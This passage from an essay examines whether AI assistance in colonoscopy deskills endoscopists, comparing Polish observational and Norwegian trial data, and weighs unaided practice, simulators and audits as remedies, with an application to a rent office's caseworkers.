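| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
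|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The last row shows why a tester needs a measurement from before the doctors started using the computer. Their detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterwards it was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so comparing only the later colonoscopies would show an improvement even though both rates were lower than the original. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it.

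The study was observational, though, and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months; they might have changed their habits instead.

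The objection about workload is weaker than it looks because the figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from the waiting list, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of these procedures. But the patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed.

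The study's own figures give other reasons for doubt. Most of the fall came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell furthest at centres where they had started high, as one would expect if some of those centres had just had an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating.

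A Norwegian trial has since tested the same fear in a different way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

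| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The trainees' apparent lasting gain (36.3%) disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The three trainees with the lowest rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

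The trial is larger than the Polish study and compares each doctor's results across phases, but all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. By the last phase, the trainees were on average 17 months further into their training, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some trainees also did few colonoscopies, in one case only 14, which makes a modest loss hard to detect. Ordinary learning is less likely to have hidden a loss among experienced doctors, so their result is more reassuring.

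It isn't a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. This would fit Osmani's idea of changed habits. A doctor who is used to waiting for a coloured box may search less carefully on the day it is missing, and recover after a few weeks without it. If so, a sudden failure would be more dangerous than a planned withdrawal, and an office that tested its staff a month after switching off the computer would miss the worst of the effect.

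Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, though they might have done so over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems fair. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how far that performance will fall.

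### Practising without the computer or in a simulator

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who stop practising one skill may redirect their attention to others, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors would need if the AI failed. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, either during routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The letter includes no trial of either kind of practice.

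Bainbridge had proposed the same two remedies for plant operators. They have different strengths:

| | Unaided practice at work | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Real ones, in their usual mix | Rare faults, as often as the trainer likes |
| Feedback | Often late, or none | Immediate |
| Main cost | Patients or claimants go without the computer's help | Equipment and staff time |
| Main gap | Emergencies that hardly ever happen | Faults that nobody has thought of |

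How much patients lose when doctors practise without the computer depends on how much it helps those doctors. In the Norwegian trial, AI made no detectable difference to experienced endoscopists, so their patients would probably lose little if they switched it off one day a week. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per 100 when they had AI, but they also most need to learn to search for themselves. Somebody has to decide whether they should practise without AI on their present patients, even though they would probably miss more polyps, or practise on recordings.

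Unaided work alone may also not be enough. After the AI arrived in the Polish centres, the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most schedules of practice would provide, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the fall was real, lack of practice is unlikely to explain it. A more likely cause is lack of feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. The separate audits that van de Sande and colleagues recommend would at least show doctors that their unaided detection had slipped.

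Simulators are better than manual operation for practising fault diagnosis. Bainbridge distinguished the manual skill needed to take over and stabilise a process from the cognitive skill needed to work out what has gone wrong. An hour of running a healthy plant by hand exercises the first but gives little practice in the second, whereas a simulator can repeatedly produce faults such as a leaking valve. But Bainbridge also warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that engineers may not know how a plant would behave even in a fault they can foresee. She concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than a fixed response to each fault.

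A simulator for office work need not cost much. The rent office could use old claims with known answers, including some where the computer had failed, and show caseworkers their mistakes immediately. It could also have them decide a few current claims each week without the computer, and check a sample of those decisions. Comparing the two sets of results would help the office tell lost skill from changed habits. Caseworkers know that the old claims are a test and will probably try hard on them. If their scores stay steady on the old claims but fall on the current ones, they still have the skill but have stopped using it, so more training is unlikely to help.
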